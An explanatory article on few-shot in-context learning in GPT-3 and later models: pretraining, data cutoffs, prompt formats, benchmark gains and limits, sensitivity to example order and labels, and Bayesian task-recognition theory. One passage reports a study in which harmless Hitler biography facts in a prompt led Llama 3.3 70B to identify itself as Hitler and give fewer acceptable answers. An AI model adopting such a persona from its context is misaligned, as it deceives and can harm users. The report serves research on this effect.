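# Few-shot in-context learning in GPT-3 and its limits for knowledge absent from the training data

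## GPT-3, its training text and the prompt

GPT-3 is a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting how a given text will continue. OpenAI published it in May 2020. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that the model could translate sentences, correct grammar or add numbers when a user typed a few worked examples before the question. Until then, developers usually had to train a language model further on thousands of examples of each task to get good results.

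Worked examples in a prompt can make clear what sort of answer a user wants, but they are a poor way to supply facts missing from the training text, such as a company's travel rules or last month's election result. Microsoft, which sold access to GPT-3 through its cloud service, set June 2024 as the date for retiring it. The models of 2026 are far more capable, but like GPT-3, they produce answers from fixed parameters learned in training and the text of the prompt.

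### Predicting the next token

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned", which could plausibly continue with "right", "around" or "back". A well-trained model gives those words high probabilities and "banana" a probability near zero.

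The pieces are called tokens, and each can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the average length of a token in English as about three-quarters of a word. Using fragments keeps the model's vocabulary manageable, because a few tens of thousands of them can spell any word, including one nobody has written before.

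The model computes the probabilities through a very long calculation on the text, using numbers called weights, or parameters. The weights start out random, and so do the predictions. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, improves the predictions by a routine that *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as guessing, checking and updating. Given "Mary" from the line "Mary had a little lamb", the model computes probabilities for the next word. The training program compares them with the actual next word, "had", and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made "had" more probable. It then does the same with "Mary had", and so on through the corpus. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct next word is already in it.

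The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. If the model gave "had" a probability of 0.25, the error is about 1.39. At 0.5 it is about 0.69, and at a probability of 1 it is zero. Pretraining lowers the average error over billions of tokens.

Predicting text well often requires facts. CSET gives the example "The actress that played Rose in the 1997 film Titanic is named". The most likely continuation is also the answer to a question. To write more than one token, the system picks one of the probable candidates, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again on the longer text. This choice is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers.

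When pretraining ends, the weights stop changing. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that a chatbot does not learn from its conversations while people use it, contrary to common belief. Developers may, however, use logs of those conversations to train a later version. Lin also points out that most current products have been trained further to follow instructions. The GPT-3 of 2020 was a base model, meaning it had only been pretrained, and a base model continues a text without necessarily following instructions in it. Brown and colleagues found that when they gave GPT-3 the first sentence of a news story, it often continued as though the sentence were a tweet and added replies. A user therefore had to write a text whose natural continuation was the answer.

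### Size, sources and cutoff

GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, about ten times as many as any earlier model of the same general design. Its predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens drawn in unequal proportions from five sources.

| Source | Share of training | Size (tokens) | Passes through the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 60% | 410 billion | 0.44 |
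| WebText2 | 22% | 19 billion | 2.9 |
| Books2 | 8% | 55 billion | 0.43 |
| Books1 | 8% | 12 billion | 1.9 |
| Wikipedia (English) | 3% | 3 billion | 3.4 |

Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages. OpenAI took 41 of its monthly instalments, covering 2016 to 2019, and reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. It trained a classifier to score each page from 0 to 1 by its resemblance to text that the company regarded as good, such as Wikipedia and books. It then kept each page with probability (2 − *s*)⁻⁹, where *s* is the page's score. A page with a score of 1 was always kept, one with a score of 0.5 had a chance of about 1 in 38, and one with a score of 0 had a chance of 1 in 512. WebText2 consists of web pages that OpenAI found by following links, and the two book collections also came from the internet. About 93% of the words in the training data were English.

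As the table shows, Wikipedia made up well under 1% of the available text, but OpenAI trained GPT-3 on it more than three times over. Training covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl. So a fact that appeared on a single ordinary web page in 2018, before the cutoff, may never have entered GPT-3's training, even if the page passed the filter. A fact from a Wikipedia article came up several times, and probably appeared on other sites as well.

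The training cutoff is the date after which no text entered the training data. Microsoft's list of retired models gives October 2019 for the original GPT-3, listed as "davinci", which is before the Covid-19 pandemic. *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021), a study of errors in machine-written prose, chose test articles from January 2020 because they were too recent to be in GPT-3's training text but came before the surge in pandemic news that began in February. Several later models with similar names had later cutoffs. Microsoft gives June 2021 for text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and OpenAI's *davinci-002* page gives September 2021 for the model that replaced the original. Someone who remembers "GPT-3" answering a question about early 2021 was probably using one of these.

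The other limit is the context window, the most text the model can take into account at once. For GPT-3 this was 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,400 words, and the instructions, examples, question and answer all had to fit inside it. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) cites a window of one million tokens for Google's Gemini models, nearly five hundred times as large.

### One task, three prompts

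The prompt is the text that a user gives the model to continue. Brown and colleagues compared three kinds, which differ only in how many worked examples they contain. Grammar correction, one of the tasks in their paper, makes the difference easy to see. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and no example:

```
Correct the grammar of each sentence.
She have two brother. →
```

A one-shot prompt adds a single example, an input together with the output that the user would have wanted:

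```
Correct the grammar of each sentence.
I eated the purple berries. → I ate the purple berries.
She have two brother. →
```

A few-shot prompt contains several:

```
Correct the grammar of each sentence.
I eated the purple berries. → I ate the purple berries.
The patient was died. → The patient died.
Janet broke Bill on the finger. → Janet broke Bill's finger.
She have two brother. →
```

In all three cases the desired continuation is "She has two brothers." Given the zero-shot prompt, a base model might instead comment on the mistake or write another faulty sentence, as in a school exercise. The examples in the other two prompts make those continuations less likely because they set a pattern of a faulty sentence, an arrow and a corrected sentence of about the same length. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit in the context window. Pairs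 this short take fewer than 20 tokens each, so around a hundred would fit, but far fewer fit when every example includes a long passage.

Examples can also leave parts of a task unspecified. In the grammar test, GPT-3 had to correct a clumsy sentence about Mary arranging for John "to rent a house cheap" in St. Louis. Its output was fluent but omitted the word "cheap", losing part of the meaning. The preceding corrections had not established that every detail must be kept.

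In-context learning is adapting to a task from the text of the prompt alone. The word "learning" can mislead, because the model's weights do not change. If the user deletes the examples and starts again, they no longer have any effect. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or uses them to identify one it had already learned in pretraining.

Fine-tuning is further training on data that developers choose for a purpose. To fine-tune a model for grammar correction, a developer would collect perhaps tens of thousands of sentence pairs. The training program would measure the probability the model assigned to each corrected sentence and adjust the weights to raise it, just as in pretraining. The model could then correct sentences without examples in the prompt. However, every task requires a new dataset and training run, and the model may learn accidental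 regularities in a narrow dataset. In 2020 fine-tuned models still had the best results on most standard tests. Brown and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-3 because they wanted to measure what one unchanged model could do across many tasks.

### Where a fact can come from

Each time GPT-3 produces a token, the calculation has two inputs: the weights, and the text in the context window. In symbols, the model computes

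p(next token | prompt; θ),

where θ stands for the 175 billion weights and the prompt includes whatever the model has already written. Choosing a token from these probabilities adds an element of chance, but chance carries no information about the world. A fact in the answer must therefore have come from the training text by way of the weights, or from the prompt. Researchers call facts of the first sort parametric knowledge; "stored knowledge" is a plainer name. A question that the model must answer from stored knowledge, with no source text in the prompt, is a closed-book question.

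Lin adds external memory, meaning the user profiles, documents and databases that a product keeps outside the model. *Beyond the Parameters* (2026), a technical survey, counts retrieved documents as a separate kind of context. In both cases the facts still reach the model through the prompt, because stored material affects the answer only once software copies some of it into the text that the model continues.

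Suppose that a firm reimburses hotel bills up to €140 a night and states this only in an internal handbook. The figure was never on the public web, so it cannot be in GPT-3's weights. If an employee asks GPT-3 for the limit, the model can still produce a sum, because a sum usually follows such a question, and it might even be right by luck. Twenty examples of well-formed questions and answers about other firms' expenses would improve the wording of the reply but would not supply the figure. If one of the examples happened to mention the €140, the model could repeat it, but any other sentence in the prompt that stated the limit would serve equally well. Reasoning is a partial exception, because a model can sometimes work out an answer that is not stated anywhere, for instance by adding two numbers, provided it has the numbers.

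GPT-3's weights may also hold outdated information about events after the cutoff. The Tokyo Olympics were held in summer 2021, but every text that OpenAI could have collected by October 2019 placed them in 2020, so GPT-3 would tend to give the old date in answer to a closed-book question. Only a prompt that mentions the postponement can correct this, and even that may fail. Augenstein (2026) notes in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that language models often ignore text in the prompt when it conflicts with what they learned in training.

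Brown and colleagues met the same limit when they had GPT-3 write news articles. Their prompt contained three earlier articles as examples, followed by a real headline and subtitle from early 2020, and GPT-3 wrote the article. With the examples, GPT-3 stopped treating headlines as tweets. But Brown and colleagues noted that it had "no access to the specific facts" behind the headline. Given a headline about a split among United Methodists over gay marriage, it wrote that the breakaway group would be called the "Christian Methodist denomination", a name that appeared in neither the headline nor the subtitle. The article read like a newspaper story and did not indicate that the name was a guess.

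Many current assistants can also search the web or a user's files, and OpenAI recommends such tools for information newer than a model's training cutoff. These tools add the text they find to the prompt, so the model still gets the missing fact from the prompt.

A developer can also train a missing fact into the weights, but this requires another training run. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes the same choice for models of October 2026: knowledge missing from the pretrained weights must either be included as text with every question or be added to the weights by further training, which takes time and must be repeated whenever the knowledge changes.

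The worked examples in a prompt usually contain no information about the fact in question. This raises the questions of what examples change in the output of a model whose weights stay fixed, and what they cannot change, however many fit in the context window.

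## What examples in the prompt did for GPT-3

Brown and colleagues measured the effect of worked examples by giving GPT-3 the same questions with and without them, on more than two dozen published test sets and several tasks they invented. For each question, their program drew K examples at random from the task's training set, which researchers normally use for fine-tuning, and placed them above the question, separated by one or two line breaks. K was zero, one or some larger number. More examples usually helped, but not always. Where a dataset had a separate portion for trials, the researchers tried a few values of K on it and used the best one for the test questions. The few-shot scores therefore depend partly on labelled data that never appeared in the prompt.

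For multiple-choice questions, a program computed the probability GPT-3 gave each option as a continuation of the prompt and took the most probable option as its answer. Because an option's probability is a product of numbers below one, longer options are at a disadvantage, so the program compared probabilities per token. On three datasets, it instead divided each option's probability after the question by its probability after the bare word "Answer:", which removes the advantage of phrases that are common in any context. For translation, arithmetic and other open tasks, GPT-3 wrote an answer, and the program compared it with a correct one.

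OpenAI ran the tests on eight models of the same design. The smallest had 125 million weights, and GPT-3 proper is the largest.

### Fixing the form of the answer

In a test called LAMBADA, a model reads a passage and has to predict its last word. A language model has no way of knowing that the passage should stop there. After "She handed her ticket to the", the word "old" is a perfectly good continuation, but it cannot be the end. Even so, GPT-3 got 76.2% right with no examples, against 68.0% for the best earlier system. Brown and colleagues then recast the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises, which looked roughly like this:

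```
Ruth lent her bicycle to Omar. A week later she asked for it back from ____. → Omar
The band had a singer, a guitarist and a ____. → drummer
He searched the house for his keys and found them in his coat ____. →
```

With 15 examples in this format, accuracy rose to 86.4%. With one example it fell to 72.5%, worse than with none, and this drop occurred at every model size. The researchers guessed that a model needs several examples to recognise the pattern. The blanks also mattered, since GPT-3 scored 77.8% with examples that lacked them, barely above its zero-shot score.

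Translation also improved with examples, though one was often sufficient. BLEU, the usual measure, scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how closely it overlaps with a human one. From Romanian into English, GPT-3 scored 19.9 with only an instruction, 38.6 with one example and 39.5 with 64. A single pair of sentences cannot teach a model Romanian, so the ability must have come from pretraining. From English into Romanian, GPT-3 scored only 21.0 with 64 examples, more than ten points below earlier systems that had learned without paired translations.

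Examples could also set the form of a longer text, as they did for GPT-3's news articles. About 80 American readers distinguished these articles from human-written ones with 52% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Examples also raised scores on closed-book questions, but the gains varied widely between question sets.

### Setting an unfamiliar task

Translations are common on the web, so Brown and colleagues also tested whether examples could convey a task that the training text was unlikely to contain. They distorted 10,000 common English words in five ways and asked GPT-3 to recover the originals, with 100 examples in each few-shot prompt.

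| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove inserted symbols (s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n → succession) | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Undo a rotation of the letters (lyinevitab → inevitably) | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Unscramble all but the first two and last two letters | 8.9% | 25.9% | 39.7% |
| Unscramble all but the first and last letters | 2.3% | 8.6% | 15.1% |
| Reverse the word (stcejbo → objects) | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

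These gains are much larger than those on LAMBADA. The puzzles are harder for GPT-3 than they look because its input consists of tokens, not letters. GPT-3 almost never solved the reversed-word task in the last row, even though a hundred examples make the task clear to any reader. This result shows a limit of examples, which can specify an operation but do not help if the model cannot carry it out.

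In arithmetic, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers correctly 76.9% of the time with no examples, 99.6% with one and 100% with 50. Its accuracy reached 80.2% on three-digit addition but fell to about 25% on four-digit sums and 10% on five-digit ones. To check whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers, the researchers searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit additions, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17. They found two of 2,000 subtractions. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a one, which suggests that GPT-3 was calculating rather than recalling answers.

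GPT-3 also did better with examples on analogy questions from older versions of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. It answered 53.7% correctly with no examples in the prompt and 65.2% with 20. The average college applicant scored 57%.

### Where examples added little

Examples made no clear difference on the Winograd schemas, 273 short puzzles about which noun a pronoun refers to. GPT-3 scored 88.3%, 89.7% and 88.6% with zero, one and several examples. On the harder part of ARC, a set of multiple-choice questions from school science exams, it scored 51.4%, 53.2% and 51.5%. The options in a multiple-choice question make the form of the answer fairly clear, and examples built from other questions seldom contain the science needed to answer it. Examples did help on some tests, such as OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, where 100 examples raised the score from 57.6% to 65.4%.

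GPT-3 also did poorly when it had to compare two pieces of text. In the WiC test, the model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "outfitter" in a sentence about a safari and one about buying boots. GPT-3 scored 49.4% with 32 examples, no better than chance, and rewording the task did not help. It did little better than chance on ANLI, where it had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Brown and colleagues suggested that reading only from left to right may make a model poorly suited to looking back and comparing passages.

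WiC is one of eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a benchmark that researchers used in 2020 to rank language systems. With 32 examples per task in its prompts, or 256 in total, GPT-3 averaged 71.8. That was slightly higher than the 69.0 scored by BERT-Large, an older and much smaller Google model that researchers had fine-tuned on about 125,000 examples, but 17 points below the best fine-tuned system, which scored 89.0.

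### The effect of model size

Smaller models gained less from examples and sometimes scored lower with them. The table gives zero-shot and few-shot scores for four of the eight model sizes. Winogrande is a larger and harder successor to the Winograd schemas. The SuperGLUE figures come from its development questions, so they differ slightly from the official score.

| Weights | LAMBADA, zero → few | Winogrande, zero → few | SuperGLUE, zero → few |
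|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 42.7 → 22.0 | 52.0 → 51.3 | 40.6 → 50.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 63.6 → 57.0 | 58.7 → 59.1 | 49.6 → 60.0 |
| 13 billion | 72.5 → 81.3 | 67.9 → 70.0 | 54.4 → 66.9 |
| 175 billion | 76.2 → 86.4 | 70.2 → 77.7 | 58.2 → 73.2 |

On LAMBADA, the fill-in-the-blank format halved the smallest model's score and raised the largest model's by ten points. Scores rose most steeply with model size on the task of removing symbols from words. With 100 examples, the model with 13 billion weights solved 27.3% of the puzzles and GPT-3 solved 67.2%. OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same amount of text, so the larger models were evidently better both at the tasks and at using examples.

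### Test questions in the training text

A high score means less if the test questions and answers were in the model's pretraining data. Before training, OpenAI searched the training text for any run of 13 words that also appeared in a test and removed each match along with the 200 characters around it. A bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books, and retraining GPT-3 to fix this would have cost too much.

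Brown and colleagues checked whether overlap between test questions and training documents had affected GPT-3's scores. They marked a question as "dirty" if it shared a run of words with any training document. For most tests the run was 8 to 13 words, depending on the length of the questions. They then scored GPT-3 on only the clean questions. In a quarter of the tests they marked more than half the questions as dirty, but the clean scores were mostly close to the full ones. On LAMBADA, GPT-3 scored 86.0% on the clean questions and 86.4% on all of them. Many matches were harmless because the training text contained a background passage but not the question about it.

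Some test questions had also leaked into the training text, including 132 of the Winograd schemas in a different layout, and GPT-3 did about 2.6% worse on the schemas that had not leaked. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, it scored three points lower on the questions that were not flagged as possible leaks. A model 25 times smaller, with far less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop, so the flagged questions may have been easier. OpenAI dropped several tests, including four built from Wikipedia, because the training text contained nearly all of them.

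The method is imperfect because clean questions may differ in difficulty from dirty ones, and a search for identical wording misses paraphrases. But leakage threatens the absolute scores more than it threatens the gains from examples, since a memorised answer would also raise the zero-shot score.

### Order and labels

Brown and colleagues drew new examples for most questions, so their scores average over many prompts. Someone who writes a single prompt may do much better or worse. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues gave the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model four film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and asked it to label others. Changing only the order of the four examples could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%.

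Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of four examples on models of different sizes and found a similar spread. They found no order that was good in general. How well an order worked for the 2.7-billion-weight model was almost unrelated to how well it worked for full-sized GPT-3 (a correlation of 0.05). Size helped on the easier tasks. Across different prompts, the full-sized model's accuracy on film reviews averaged 93.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. Its accuracy at telling subjective sentences from objective ones averaged 71.2%, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points.

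Zhao and colleagues traced much of the instability to a bias towards certain labels. GPT-3 favoured the label that occurred most often in the examples, and it favoured labels near the end of the prompt even more strongly. When three positive examples were followed by a negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of new sentences negative. It also favoured words common in its pretraining text. In a test with 14 equally frequent topics, it predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist".

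Their correction is to measure this bias and divide it out. The user keeps the prompt but replaces the question with something empty, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label the same probability. In one of their prompts, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%, which leaves 38.2% for "Negative". For a real question, the user divides each label's probability by the one it got for "N/A":

score(label) = p(label | examples, question) / p(label | examples, "N/A")

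If the model then gives a review 55% for positive and 45% for negative, the corrected scores are 0.55/0.618 = 0.89 and 0.45/0.382 = 1.18, so the answer becomes negative. The method raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points and needs no further labelled data. However, Lu and colleagues found that results still varied widely with the order of the examples after the correction.

### What examples add to newer models

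Developers now train most models to follow instructions, and this training does part of what examples did for GPT-3. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested this on two sets of mathematics problems, using examples with full worked solutions. Strong models such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5 did as well or better with no examples once the researchers corrected an error in the scoring. The scoring program had taken the last number in a reply as the answer, although the instruction asked models to put the answer in a box. Examples had seemed to help because they led models to end their replies in a way the program could read. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" usually made little difference. Older models such as Meta's Llama 2 still solved more problems with examples.

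*FewMMBench* (2026) found the same difference in models that take both images and text. Instruction-trained models gained little from four or eight examples, while some base models gained more than ten points.

On tasks whose labels depend on convention or judgement, examples can still help a lot. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (Kweon, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested an instruction-trained Llama model with eight billion weights. Its score on science questions stayed at 92% with random examples. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the model scored 44.1% with no examples and 46.4% with random ones, but 66.3% when a program picked the examples most similar in meaning to the question. In *FewMMBench*, however, similar examples had no clear advantage over random ones. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), four examples improved Qwen3-8B's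 detection of sarcasm by about ten points, whether or not the model reasoned step by step first. Larger models gained less, and Qwen3-8B lost four points on a test of sorting questions by type.

Newer models with larger context windows can be tested with more examples than GPT-3 could take. *The Few-shot Dilemma* (Tang, Tuncel and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on sorting software requirements into two classes, with up to 160 examples in the prompt. GPT-4o and three others did best with about 5 to 20 examples and slowly got worse with more. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, and one Mistral model kept improving. At its best setting, a Llama model with eight billion weights scored 95%, against 94% for the best fine-tuned model in the comparison. Earlier work cited in the paper found steady gains from hundreds of examples on tasks with many possible labels. The two findings are compatible, because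 a few examples are enough to define two classes, whereas a task with a hundred labels needs at least a hundred examples just to show each label once.

*Order Matters* (2025) confirmed that the order of examples still has a significant effect and that orders that work well everywhere are hard to find. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) moved an unchanged block of five examples. Placing the block after the question instead of before it changed over 30% of the answers on question-answering tasks without improving accuracy. Larger models' answers generally changed less.

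Examples still help the strongest models on artificial tasks. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) used invented networks whose points were named after fruit, and the model had to name the fruit two steps to the right. With 32 solved examples in the prompt, GPT-6.1-Terra got more than 80% right. The researchers turned off its reasoning and limited its reply to 16 tokens, so a model allowed to work through the network step by step might need the examples less.

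## How the model uses the examples

Brown and colleagues left open whether examples teach GPT-3 a new task or identify one it already knows. In 2023, Jane Pan and colleagues called the first possibility task learning, in which the model learns a new rule connecting inputs to outputs from the examples, and the second task recognition.

When the prompt labels film reviews "positive" and "negative", a model trained on thousands of reviews needs only one or two examples to pick up the task, and can then judge new reviews by what those words mean. If the labels are instead "foo" for favourable reviews and "bar" for hostile ones, the model has to get their meanings from the prompt, because nothing in the pretraining text links "foo" with praise.

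### Weighing candidate tasks

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, set out a theory of task recognition based on the coherence of ordinary documents. A short biography tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, and a model predicts the next words better if it recognizes that the text is a biography. A prompt with the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", looks like pieces of several biographies, so the most likely next word is "Polish". Xie and colleagues call the hidden theme of a document its concept, which in a prompt made of examples is the task.

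The theory describes the model's prediction with a formula:

p(y | x, D) = Σ_θ p(y | x, θ) · p(θ | x, D)

Here D is the set of examples, x is the new question, y is a possible answer, and θ is now a candidate task rather than the model's weights. p(θ | x, D) is the probability that θ is the intended task given the whole prompt, and p(y | x, θ) is the probability of y if θ is the intended task. The prediction is the average of what all the candidate tasks would predict, weighted by each task's probability.

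Nobody programmed GPT-3 to calculate this average, but *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) explains why pretraining would push a model towards it. With unlimited training text, the average training error is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the real frequencies of the continuations. If the text comes from a mixture of tasks, those frequencies are the weighted average in the formula. A model that predicts well therefore gives roughly the same probabilities as the formula, whatever calculation it performs.

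Suppose a prompt pairs countries with cities, and the task can only be naming the capital or naming the largest city. Lists of capitals are more common, so assume the capital task has a prior probability (its probability before any examples) of 0.9 and the largest-city task 0.1. The user wants the largest city and writes "Australia → Sydney". This line would be a common mistake under the capital task, so assume it is only nine times more likely under the largest-city task.

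Bayes' rule multiplies each task's probability by the likelihood of the example and rescales the results to add up to one. The largest-city task gets 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and the capital task gets 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so they are now equally probable. A second example of the same strength, perhaps "Turkey → Istanbul", makes it 8.1 against 0.9, or 90%. A third makes it 72.9 against 0.9, or 98.8%. After n such examples,

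odds of the intended task = (0.1 / 0.9) × 9ⁿ

The odds in favour of the intended task grow exponentially with the number of examples that distinguish it, so a few can be enough. Examples that fit both tasks equally well don't change the odds. "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris" are correct for both capitals and largest cities, so the model still favours "Washington" over "New York" for the United States.

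Tong and colleagues tested this by having the model name a sport for each country. One set of examples used distinctive national sports, and another used sports that several rules could explain. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights gave the intended answer 60% of the time with eight distinctive examples and 20% of the time with eight ambiguous ones.

The formula also predicts an S-shaped curve, in which the probability rises slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off near one. In a 2026 forum post, *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues found such a curve when they put harmless biographical facts about Hitler, written as questions and answers, into the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B. After about six facts, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time. Its score for acceptable answers to unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53. Other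 mechanisms could produce an S-shaped curve, so the fit is only modest support for the theory.

The simple formula does not easily explain why the order of the examples matters. Multiplication gives the same product in any order, yet reordering four examples could change GPT-3's accuracy greatly. Xie and colleagues' full theory is more complicated because it accounts for how prompts differ from ordinary text. No biography goes straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", for example, and each such join gives the model misleading evidence. They proved that the prediction still becomes the best possible one as examples are added, provided that each example carries more evidence about the task than the joins distort. Longer examples help because their inputs carry evidence too.

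Xie and colleagues trained small models on synthetic text that fitted their assumptions. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. In some settings, the models did worse with a few examples than with none, then recovered as more were added. GPT-3's accuracy on LAMBADA followed the same pattern. The researchers suspect that an unfamiliar layout interferes with the model's predictions until there are enough examples to make up for it.

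### Tasks with no prior weight

A task with a prior probability of zero stays at zero, because zero times any number is zero. But a task that starts at one in a billion, with the same ninefold evidence from each example, reaches 78% after ten examples. In this account, more examples can make up for a task being rare in the training text, but not for it being absent.

Xie and colleagues assumed in their proof that the task was among those behind the training text, and they also tested what happens when it is not. They generated 1,000 synthetic training documents, about 10 million tokens, from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of examples, up to 64, on prompts built from those concepts, but in-context learning failed on prompts built from five new, randomly generated ones.

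Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, look for ways around this limit. They agree that the formula can never select a task with no prior weight. But a person or program can sometimes split such a task into steps that the model does know, and the examples then only have to identify each step. They tested this on seven-digit addition, using a Llama model with three billion weights that they had trained further to add six-digit numbers. One plan used six-digit addition, one-digit addition and multiplication by ten, all of which the model had practised. Another plan, whose intermediate sums still had seven digits, did worse than asking for the answer directly. Errors also build up from step to step, so one weak step can spoil the result. The researchers supplied the plans themselves and did not study how a model might find one.

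Unfamiliar notation is a smaller obstacle than an unfamiliar task. In the same paper, Tong and colleagues gave the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model three-digit additions with "×" in place of "+", but kept the sums as the answers. The probabilities of the correct digits changed sharply with each added example at first, then settled. When the wrong sign varied at random between "×", "/" and "−", the probabilities were still changing sharply after dozens of examples. The model has to adjust to a consistent misuse of a symbol only once, but it has to adjust again each time the misuse changes.

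The claim about zero priors is hard to test outside synthetic data, because nobody can list the tasks to which a real model gives some weight. Those tasks may include very general procedures. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model could handle some unseen concepts if it had learned operations such as copying and reordering. "Give the new item the label that similar items have above" may be a procedure of this kind, and a model that recognised it could apply labels that were new to it. On that reading, a model given the "foo" and "bar" prompt recognises a general procedure and learns a specific rule at the same time.

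### Random, swapped and invented labels

In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues found that replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones barely hurt the performance of 12 models, including GPT-3, on classification and multiple-choice tasks. Random labels should have done much more harm if the models were learning a rule from the examples. The examples seemed to matter mainly because they showed what the inputs looked like, which labels were possible and how to lay out the answer.

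Pan and colleagues separated the two processes by changing the labels. With random labels, the model can use only task recognition, because there is no rule to learn. With abstract labels, such as arbitrary symbols, it can use only task learning, because they have no meaning to recognise. Accuracy with random labels was well above chance but did not improve with larger models or more examples, while accuracy with abstract labels improved with both.

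Swapping the labels, so that every favourable review is marked "negative" and every hostile one "positive", makes the meaning of the labels conflict with the pattern in the examples. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reported that small models answered according to the meaning and only large ones followed the examples. Small models still had difficulty following swapped labels in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), where their predictions matched those labels 51.6% of the time on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another, which is close to chance. The paper also reports that the models overrode the meaning of the labels in 0% of cases, but this figure is uninformative because it counts answers that match both the true label and its opposite, which is impossible with two labels.

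*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) measures how much of an answer comes from the examples and how much from the meaning of the labels. The margin is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the label consistent with the examples and the probability of the other label. The models received each prompt twice, once with natural labels (such as "animal" and "food") and once with the same two words swapped. With natural labels, the examples and the meaning favor the same label, so the margin is the sum of their effects. Swapping the labels makes them favor different labels, so the margin becomes the effect of the examples minus the effect of the meaning. The table shows the results for four base models of the Qwen3 family, with 12 examples in the prompt.

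| Weights | Margin, natural labels | Margin, swapped labels | Part due to the examples | Part due to word meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

In the smallest model the two parts cancel out. Both grow with model size, but the part due to the examples grows faster. When the labels are swapped, the largest model gives the label that matches the examples almost three times the probability of the other label. In an instruction-trained version of the four-billion-weight model, both parts are about 2.5 times larger and their ratio is almost unchanged.

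This split may also reconcile the results of the label experiments. Random labels form no consistent pattern, so the model relies on the meaning of the label words and usually answers correctly. Abstract labels have no relevant meaning, so the model must rely on the pattern in the examples, which larger models do better. Min and colleagues' result therefore holds for tasks whose labels already mean something, and it does not show that models ignore labels in general.

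Memorised test data complicates these experiments. In *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024) found that models reproduce more of their training data when given examples than when given none, and that the inputs without their labels had the strongest effect. Examples improved performance when they raised this memorisation to a high level, around 40%. This is a correlation, but it suggests another reason why wrong labels can do so little harm on well-known test sets.

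### Rules in invented alphabets

The clearest test of task learning uses rules and symbols that the training text cannot have covered. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) is one of the largest such studies, with 1.89 million predictions from each of four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE. The nine tasks included deciding whether a string of binary digits has an even number of zeros, whether one string is the reverse of another, and whether a list of moves leads out of a maze. The prompts contained 0 to 100 examples. To guard against memorised answers, de Wynter mislabelled 5% of the entries, so a model that had learned the rule perfectly would score 95%.

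The table compares the best average score of the four models with the best of three conventional methods: a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour method and a small neural network.

| Task | Language models, best average | Best conventional method |
|---|---|---|
| Find a fixed pattern in a string | 94% | 87% |
| Check the balance of a vending machine | 81% | 84% |
| Even number of zeros | 80% | 95% |
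| Follow a series of stack operations | 73% | 72% |
| Recognise a reversed string | 61% | 72% |

The models solved the pattern task but did only modestly better than guessing on reversed strings. The comparison somewhat favors the conventional methods, because they could learn from 2,000 examples. When the models had to give the vending machine's final balance instead of a yes or no, they averaged 16% at best, and more examples hardly helped.

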